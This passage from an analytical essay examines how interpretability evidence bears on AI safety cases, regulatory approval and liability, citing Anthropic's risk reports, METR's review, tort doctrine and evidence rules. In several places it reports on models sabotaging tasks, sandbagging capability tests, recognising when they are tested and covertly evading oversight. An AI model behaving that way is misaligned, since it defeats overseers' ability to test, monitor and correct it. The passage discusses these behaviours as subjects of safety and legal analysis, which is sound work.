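Interpretability researchers also spent several person-weeks investigating the model, and others used the suppression method to make the tests more realistic. So the internal evidence mainly supported the claim that the assessment itself was reliable.

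The argument from failed sabotage is stronger for dangers that require many successful acts than for those that require only one. If a plan needs five successful acts of sabotage, and each has an independent 18% chance, the whole plan works about once in 5,300 attempts. But an 18% chance is high if a single act is enough to cause irreversible harm. The other 82% of attempts also shouldn't all be counted as detections, since the model could fail at the side task without anyone noticing.

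Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August extends the argument to Mythos 5 and to a slightly more capable internal model known as Model 2. Anthropic now rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report divides the risk into several parts and estimates each one from three factors:

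risk = probability of misalignment × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

Evidence from inside the model could reduce the first factor. A lack of ability reduces the second, and monitoring reduces the third. None of the report's eight main claims is about what researchers found inside the models. Many depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. Mowshowitz summarises the evidence for this as the models being poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at choosing when to misbehave.

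Mowshowitz thinks this is probably true for now but objects that the evidence comes from tests, which a model with covert capabilities might recognise. He finds some reassurance on this point in Anthropic's readings from natural language autoencoders, which is a useful role for internal evidence. He is less convinced that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour, because it overlooked real attacks in its own tests until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Anthropic itself acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

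In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because they thought the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

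A developer could therefore meet its burden today with evidence of what the model can't do, while barely looking inside it. But if the next model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that evidence will no longer be enough, and the developer will need better evidence that the model wouldn't cause one. METR argues that Anthropic doesn't yet have it.

METR based its review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it could check the argument but not test the models. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact any part, although METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions didn't change.

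Outside reviewers may not yet have much to verify. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove, and that no settled methods exist for measuring the risk. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. In legal terms, she thinks the burden of production needs attention before anyone can sensibly judge whether a company has met a burden of persuasion.

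### Should approval depend on the model or on its use?

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) accepts that evidence from inside a model is relevant to whether people should use it, but argues that treating this evidence as decisive is a fallacy. The paper proposes approving particular uses of a model instead of the model in general. A hospital choosing a dosing system, for example, may not need to know whether the model has hidden goals.

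Their first reason is that a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In an experiment with business consultants, AI improved the quality of work on many tasks, but on one complex task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Understanding a circuit for one task wouldn't show that the model was reliable at a similar one.

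They also point out that society doesn't demand a theory of a surgeon's brain before letting her operate. It relies on exams, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw her licence. For AI, Konrad and colleagues propose six conditions:

- the approval covers a defined use
- someone can check the outputs
- someone monitors results after release
- a named party is responsible
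- people affected can challenge decisions
- there is a procedure for withdrawing approval

Each condition scores 1 if the deployment meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and the overall score is the lowest of the six. A dosing system with excellent evidence from inside the model but no monitoring would score 0, and the hospital couldn't use it. A score of 1 would only allow the authorities to consider approval.

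Konrad and colleagues also cite a medical study in which researchers could detect hazards from a model's internal representations much better than the model responded to them in its output, a gap of 53 points. They take this as a warning that understanding may not lead to correct action. The result is also a reason to look inside, since a monitor that read those representations could have alerted a doctor to hazards the model's answers didn't address.

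Their proposal suits the dosing system well because pharmacists can check doses, errors show up fairly quickly, and the hospital can switch the system off. But such safeguards are often missing. Konrad and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9.0% of the documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States included plans for a forward-looking study after release.

The proposal is less convincing for a model that might deliberately hide what it would do, because most of the evidence would come from tests the model might recognise. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. It scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a score of 0.83 means that the model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a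 random real one 83% of the time.

The comparison with surgeons also fails here. An exam can show that a surgeon is able to operate, even though she knows she is being tested, because she can't fake the skill, but she could easily fake good intentions. Society mostly trusts surgeons' intentions because of long experience with human beings, and it has much less experience with AI models. A model could also pass a test for dangerous abilities by pretending to lack them, and Konrad and colleagues cite evidence that researchers can prompt or train models to do this.

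They respond that regulators should use several kinds of independent evaluator and keep monitoring after release. More evaluators will help if their tests differ, but not if the model detects that they are all tests. Monitoring helps when harm is frequent, visible and reversible, like most dosing errors. It is a poor substitute for pre-release evidence when the danger is a single catastrophic act. A regulator has good reason to want evidence from inside the model for that kind of risk, even though current tools may not provide enough.

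### Does the decision-maker understand the evidence?

Even a sound safety case can fail if the person deciding on release doesn't understand it. In the past, producing a good case was evidence that its writers understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that it is becoming weaker evidence, because developers are under pressure to move quickly and can use AI to write arguments that merely seem coherent.

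They propose assessing the understanding directly. The decision-maker would have to show that they understand the system and its setting, the argument for its safety, the decision itself, and why people have framed the decision that way. They should be able to explain each of these, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. The decision-maker would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

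The proposal usefully accepts simplifications, which the paper calls "felicitous falsehoods", when they are true enough for the decision being made. An attribution graph, for instance, may be true enough for choosing which feature to test next, but not for declaring that the model has no circuit for deception. An official who can't explain the difference between these uses probably shouldn't rely on the graph to approve a release.

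Barrett and colleagues tried their method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They considered the danger that the agent might secretly pursue its own aims. The analysis led them to change both the safety argument and the design of the system, which suggests that the method is useful for more than documentation. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but haven't yet tried them on anyone. They found that a company in this position would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which developers don't currently provide to customers.

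Their list of things the decision-maker doesn't understand could matter a lot in a close case. Suppose an official writes, "I can't tell whether this model recognised its safety tests." Without other evidence, that admission would count against whoever carries the burden of persuasion.

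## Whether developers should have to explain failures because they can look inside

The patient who received the wrong dose can show that the model wrote "grams". Finding out why may require the model's weights, a log of the run and people who can experiment on its activations, and often only the developer has all of these. Some people conclude that developers should have to explain their models' failures, but better interpretability tools could also be a reason to expect more evidence from the patient.

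### The argument from access

1. The party that can produce a piece of evidence most cheaply should have to produce it.
2. After a failure, that party is usually the developer, which holds the weights, the logs and the tools.
3. Better interpretability tools let the developer learn more from what it holds.
4. So as the tools improve, developers should have to produce more evidence about failures.

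Courts have often been reluctant to order this kind of disclosure. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Sarah Cen, Hannah Ismael and Lucia Zheng examined 24 disputes over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA for criminal trials, and found that courts declined to compel disclosure in 21. A California court thought that expert testimony and published studies were enough to assess the program. A New Jersey court disagreed, noting that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven studies before it. An audit of a similar program had also found that its code discarded some of the DNA data, which nobody could have learned from the written description. That audit was possible only because another court had ordered the code's release.

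Cen and colleagues use the term "privatization of proof" for cases where a company controls the evidence that a claimant needs to justify a request for that evidence. They list seven things that developers usually have more of: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. A patient who received only the weights could do very little with them, because the patient would still lack the expertise, computing power and infrastructure.

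They also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. If the developer won't release its weights, it could let the patient's expert rerun the model on edited notes, or run agreed experiments while the expert watches. But the expert must still be able to answer the same question. Rerunning the model can show that "mgm" led to the error, but not which activations were involved.

For deciding these disputes, Cen and colleagues propose a test with three steps. The court first asks whether the patient could already prove the claim, or would fail even with everything the developer has. In either case, it orders nothing more. Otherwise it compares the request with the least access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim, and goes on only if

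benefit of request / risk of request ≥ benefit of minimum access / risk of minimum access

Finally, the developer can offer an alternative that is just as useful and has at least as good a ratio.

Interpretability matters most in the first step. A developer could once have argued that its model's weights wouldn't help the patient because nobody could interpret them. Each improvement in interpretability tools weakens that argument. But if editing the note is enough to prove the claim, the patient doesn't need to look inside the model.

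The second step works less well for large models, because the "benefit" is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access some other way. Suppose the model would cost $100 million to recreate, and letting the patient's expert query it creates a risk worth $10,000 to the developer. The ratio of benefit to risk is 10,000. Allowing supervised experiments on the activations might add $1 million to the benefit, because the patient would otherwise have to build the tools, but raise the risk to $50,000. The ratio falls to 2,020, so the request fails however informative the experiments would be. Cen and colleagues don't measure how much the access would help to prove the claim because nobody can know that before trial, but a rough estimate would be better than ignoring it.

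Developers can also object that an investigation may be expensive even if they can do it for less than anyone else. Copying a log is easy, but the experiments behind Anthropic's revised account of the Mythos 5 incident were hard, and no company could run experiments like those for every complaint. American courts already have ways to limit such costs. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a dispute over emails on old backup tapes, the court had a sample restored first and later made the party that wanted the emails pay part of the bill.

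The argument doesn't always put the burden on the developer, either. If the hospital runs a downloadable model on its own servers, the hospital holds the logs and anyone can get the weights.

### Does access justify moving the burden of persuasion?

Developers' access to their models is a good reason to give them a burden of production, but a weaker reason to give them the burden of persuasion. Once a developer has handed over its logs and test results, both sides can use them, and the developer's earlier advantage doesn't explain why it should lose if the evidence is evenly balanced.

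But if the developer withholds or destroys evidence, a court can infer that the evidence would have hurt the developer's case. Courts can also use the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*. An earlier draft of *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* notes that it helps when direct evidence is out of reach and the defendant is better placed to explain what happened. In the classic English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, who didn't have to prove how it fell. In most American states, the doctrine allows a jury to infer negligence but doesn't require it to.

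*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* proposes adapting a patent rule that shifts the burden of persuasion to cases about training data. Under the patent rule, the patent's owner must first show a substantial likelihood that a rival used the patented process and make a reasonable effort to find out whether it did. The rival must then prove that it used a different process.

The comparison with manufacturers works for training records, since a developer can look up which data it used, but it works much less well for a model's internal computations. A manufacturer knows how it made its product, but a developer may have no idea why its model wrote "grams", and even its best experiments may leave several possible explanations. If the developer loses whenever that happens, it is held responsible for uncertainty that nobody can remove.

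There may be good reasons to make a developer pay for its model's failures, such as its ability to spread the cost among its customers, but they have little to do with being able to look inside the model. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes strict liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence, as a viable option for AI, but private insurance as more efficient.

Alternatively, developers could pay into a compensation fund, so that neither side has to explain the model. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) cites the US vaccine injury fund, where about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government doesn't decide whether the vaccine caused the injury. The paper proposes that such a fund supplement lawsuits rather than replace them. That seems wise, because paying claims without investigating what went wrong gives developers little reason to find out.

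### Keeping the evidence

A duty to produce evidence is useless if the evidence no longer exists. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some business customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. Under the default, a patient who discovered the overdose after two months would find the log gone. The developer may also have retired the model by then.

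American law often can't make up for lost evidence afterwards. A company generally has to preserve evidence only once it should expect a lawsuit, so routine deletion before then is usually lawful. A federal court can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it.

Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers and the businesses that deploy AI agents keep the following by default:

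- everything that went into and came out of the model and its surrounding software, including the chain of thought
- the exact model version and settings, such as random seeds
- a record of what changed between versions
- what each tool did, what it returned and any errors

In serious cases, investigators should also get secure access to the same version of the model, running in the same software environment. Companies would keep logs for longer if an incident needed investigation or the agent was doing something risky, such as helping with financial decisions. The recommendations don't say how long the normal period should be. Thirty days is clearly too short for logs about drug doses, but those logs would contain medical records, so the hospital may be a better place to keep them.

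Companies wouldn't need to save the activations, because investigators can recompute them from the weights and the exact input. Keeping old weights isn't expensive. Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 16 gigabytes, and a model a hundred times larger would fit on a few hard drives. Running a retired model can be harder, since it may depend on old software and hardware.

A rule requiring developers to preserve logs could achieve much of what people want from shifting the burden of proof. If a developer deleted a log that the law required it to keep, it would be fair to presume a defect even without proof of bad intent, because the developer could easily have kept the log.

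### The argument from opacity

1. Some legal rules help claimants because AI models are too opaque to explain.
2. Interpretability is making models easier to explain.
3. So as it improves, claimants should lose this help and prove their cases in the ordinary way.

The EU's presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove is the obvious rule for developers to challenge. A developer might show the court a diagram of the dosing circuit and argue that the case is no longer excessively difficult to prove.

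But the presumption exists because the claimant can't explain the model, and that may still be true when the developer can. If checking the circuit would cost the patient $200,000 and the claim is worth $50,000, the difficulty is still excessive. The developer could address this by paying for an independent expert and giving them full access. If the expert could then explain the error, there would be a good case for dropping the presumption, since the patient would have the help it was meant to replace. The expert won't be able to explain every failure, because circuit tracing still leaves many answers unexplained.

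Better tools also weaken the developer's defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. A company that tells one court that experts can now trace unit errors may find it awkward to tell another court that such errors were undiscoverable.

The two claims can both be true. Investigators trace an error from the prompt that produced it, but to discover the defect before release, the developer would have had to find such a prompt among all the notes doctors might write. Tools for explaining known failures could therefore improve a lot without helping anyone find new ones. Once the first patient's case reveals the problem, however, the developer knows what to look for and, if it still controls the model, will struggle to use the same defence against a second patient.

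Developers may sometimes want to explain their models without being forced to. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that evidence of how a system operates can help developers show that they took proper care. If the dosing model had correctly flagged the unit as uncertain and the hospital's software had hidden the warning, the developer would want to prove this.

### The argument from reasonable care

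1. Developers must take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm.
2. A precaution is reasonable if it is available, affordable and reliable enough for the danger.
3. Some interpretability checks meet that description, or soon will.
4. A developer that omits such a check is negligent, even if most of its competitors omit it too.

The last step relies on a principle that American lawyers associate with *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of strengthening winds, and four other tows had taken shelter. The two tugs missed the forecasts because their masters' private radios weren't working. The tugs' owner hadn't supplied radios, and only one company on that coast did.

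Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable if maintained, and it warned of dangers that the crew couldn't learn about in any other way. The barges had been unfit for the voyage too, so the tugs' owner was liable for only half the loss of each barge. A hospital that skipped its own checks might similarly have to share the cost of an overdose.

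In a 1947 case, Hand expressed the comparison as a formula. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the harm. If a $50,000 check lowers the chance of a $10 million loss from 3% to 1%, it is worth $200,000 and the developer should carry it out.

Some interpretability checks resemble the radio more than others. Probes take so little compute that a developer can run them throughout much of a model's training, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, whereas tracing circuits for thousands of prompts would take far more work. Neither may be necessary for unit errors, because the developer can test the model on a large set of doctors' notes. The comparison with the radio is strongest when ordinary tests can't reveal the danger. The best example is a model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested.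 Suppressing that suspicion is one of the few ways to look for the problem.

### Would the check have prevented the harm?

A careless party is liable only if the missing precaution would have made a difference. Hand had unusually good evidence that it would have. Other masters had turned back after a milder forecast, and the master of one of the two tugs testified that he would have done the same if he had heard the evening report.

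If a developer skipped an interpretability check, the claimant would have to show that the check would probably have found the fault and that the developer would then have fixed it. If the check had an 80% chance of finding the fault and the developer had a 75% chance of then fixing it, the check had a 60% chance of preventing the failure, which meets the ordinary American standard. But the automated auditor using Anthropic's natural language autoencoders found the chocolate model's hidden motive in at most 15% of attempts. A developer that skipped such an audit would probably have missed the fault even if it had run the audit.

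The claimant might reply that a careful developer would have tried more than once. Five independent attempts, each with a 15% chance of finding the fault, would find it 56% of the time. But attempts on the same model are unlikely to be independent, and the developer would also need to distinguish the correct finding from any false ones.

English law may be more lenient toward a developer that follows its competitors. Under the *Bolam* rule, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies to AI, professionals aren't negligent if a responsible body of opinion in their profession accepts their practice. A developer could call as witnesses respected researchers who doubt that interpretability reliably detects deception. English courts can reject a practice that has no logical basis, but proving that is harder than proving that a better practice exists.

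### Would a duty to look discourage looking?

If a company studies its model and finds a fault, its records would help claimants prove that it knew about it. Rane writes in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the people best placed to foresee harmful behaviour therefore have the least incentive to look for it. Anthropic helped everyone else by publishing its harsher account of Mythos 5, but a claimant's lawyer could quote that account in court.

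The usual reply is that negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would have known. Rane asks two questions, "Did they know? Should they have known?", and avoiding looking helps a company only with the first. The tugs' owner couldn't excuse itself by saying its crews hadn't heard the forecast.

A rule based on what the field knows works if the rest of the field keeps learning. Dozens of companies could fit radios to tugs, but only a few developers can study the most advanced models in detail. If they all stopped doing this research, or stopped publishing it, the standard they had to meet would stop rising. The rule therefore needs support, such as compulsory testing or access for outside researchers.

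The law could also protect companies that look inside their models. Federal courts already refuse to treat repairs made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, so that people aren't afraid to make repairs. They have generally not extended this protection to investigations of the accident. Extending it to all safety research would go too far, since it could hide evidence that a company knew about a danger and released the model anyway. A narrower rule could protect research that the company promptly reports to a regulator.

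### Presumptions about AI behaviour

Several proposals would avoid the question of what the developer knew by presuming that the product was at fault. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes a presumption that would apply once a claimant showed that an AI system caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The company would then have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The company would be less liable if a customer had removed the model's safeguards. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes other proposals to treat some AI systems as automatically defective or dangerous.

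In the dosing case, confusing units is clearly a foreseeable error. The patient would still have to prove that the model caused the overdose, but wouldn't have to identify the fault inside it. The developer would struggle to defend the design, because a simple dose limit looks like a reasonable alternative. Evidence from inside the model might help the developer show that some other proposed fix would have made the model worse, but a comparison of error rates would be more convincing.

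Rane proposes that courts presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that AI shouldn't make decisions that could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut these presumptions with evidence such as independent tests on realistic cases, data and code that others can verify, and a process for reviewing new uses.

The presumption against risky uses seems too broad. It would count against a dosing system that made half as many mistakes as doctors, unless its developer could produce all this evidence. Another of Rane's grounds for rebuttal is publishing the full scope of the model's behaviour, which no developer of a language model could literally do. A narrower presumption would be easier to defend, such as one covering only serious errors in the use the developer had advertised.

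### Would a court admit the evidence?

A federal judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's evidence. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested several factors for judges to consider, including testing, publication, error rates, standards and acceptance among scientists.

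Suppose the patient's expert replays the logged run with a "grams" feature removed, and the model writes milligrams. Edits of the same size to unrelated features don't change the output. A second expert reads out a natural language autoencoder's description of the activations, in which the model was "ignoring the units to finish quickly".

| Factor | Removing the feature, with controls | One sentence from a description |
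|---|---|---|
| Testing | The other side can repeat the experiment and try other features | Hard to test, since changing a single claim rarely has a clear effect on the reconstruction |
| Error rate | Unknown for real failures, but researchers can measure it on planted faults | In released systems, the source text didn't support 76–93% of claims, though some of those may still have been right about the model |
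| Standards | None agreed, but the expert can fix the method in advance | None agreed on how many activations to read or which sentences to count |
| Publication and acceptance | Researchers have published many such experiments but dispute how to interpret them | The method dates from May 2026, and researchers dispute what its descriptions explain |

A judge could reasonably admit the experiment if the expert claims only that the answer depended on this feature in this run. The expert would need separate evidence that the feature represents grams. The judge should probably not admit the sentence about finishing quickly as proof of why the model made the error, though it might have helped the expert decide what to test.

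Even the experiment has weak points. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that interpretability can supply causal evidence for audits, but acknowledges that the field lacks standard benchmarks. It also warns of "explanation theater", compelling stories that fail under scrutiny. The developer's lawyer could add that none of the ten papers in Lin and Liu's audit had a section stating its causal assumptions.

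Measuring the error rate would help, but a small study gives only a rough estimate. If the expert's method blamed the wrong feature in 3 of 30 models with planted faults, its measured error rate would be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 24%. Some state courts mainly consider whether scientists generally accept a method, which could be a harder test for techniques this new.

### Proposed Rule 707

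Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI to reach a conclusion. It doesn't clearly apply if a hospital technician runs an automated interpretability tool and submits its explanation of the overdose to the court. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a proposed Rule 707 that would close this gap by requiring such output to meet the same standards as an expert's testimony.

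The committee published a first version in August 2025 and received mixed comments. In May 2026 it decided not to advance the rule and prepared a new draft. The new draft would normally require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced its output, though other proof could be enough in exceptional cases. The draft's explanatory note says that if nobody can explain the process, the court should usually exclude the output, unless evidence such as validation studies shows a low error rate. Under the note, judges would also consider whether others can reproduce the output, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to the system. A developer that offered results from a private interpretability tool might fail on both reproducibility and access.

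The rule isn't in force and may never be. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that it could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

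Without Rule 707, the other side would have to find another reason to exclude the technician's printout. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a solution based on the rule against hearsay, according to *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). The committee thought the hearsay rule probably didn't apply, because its remedy is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program.
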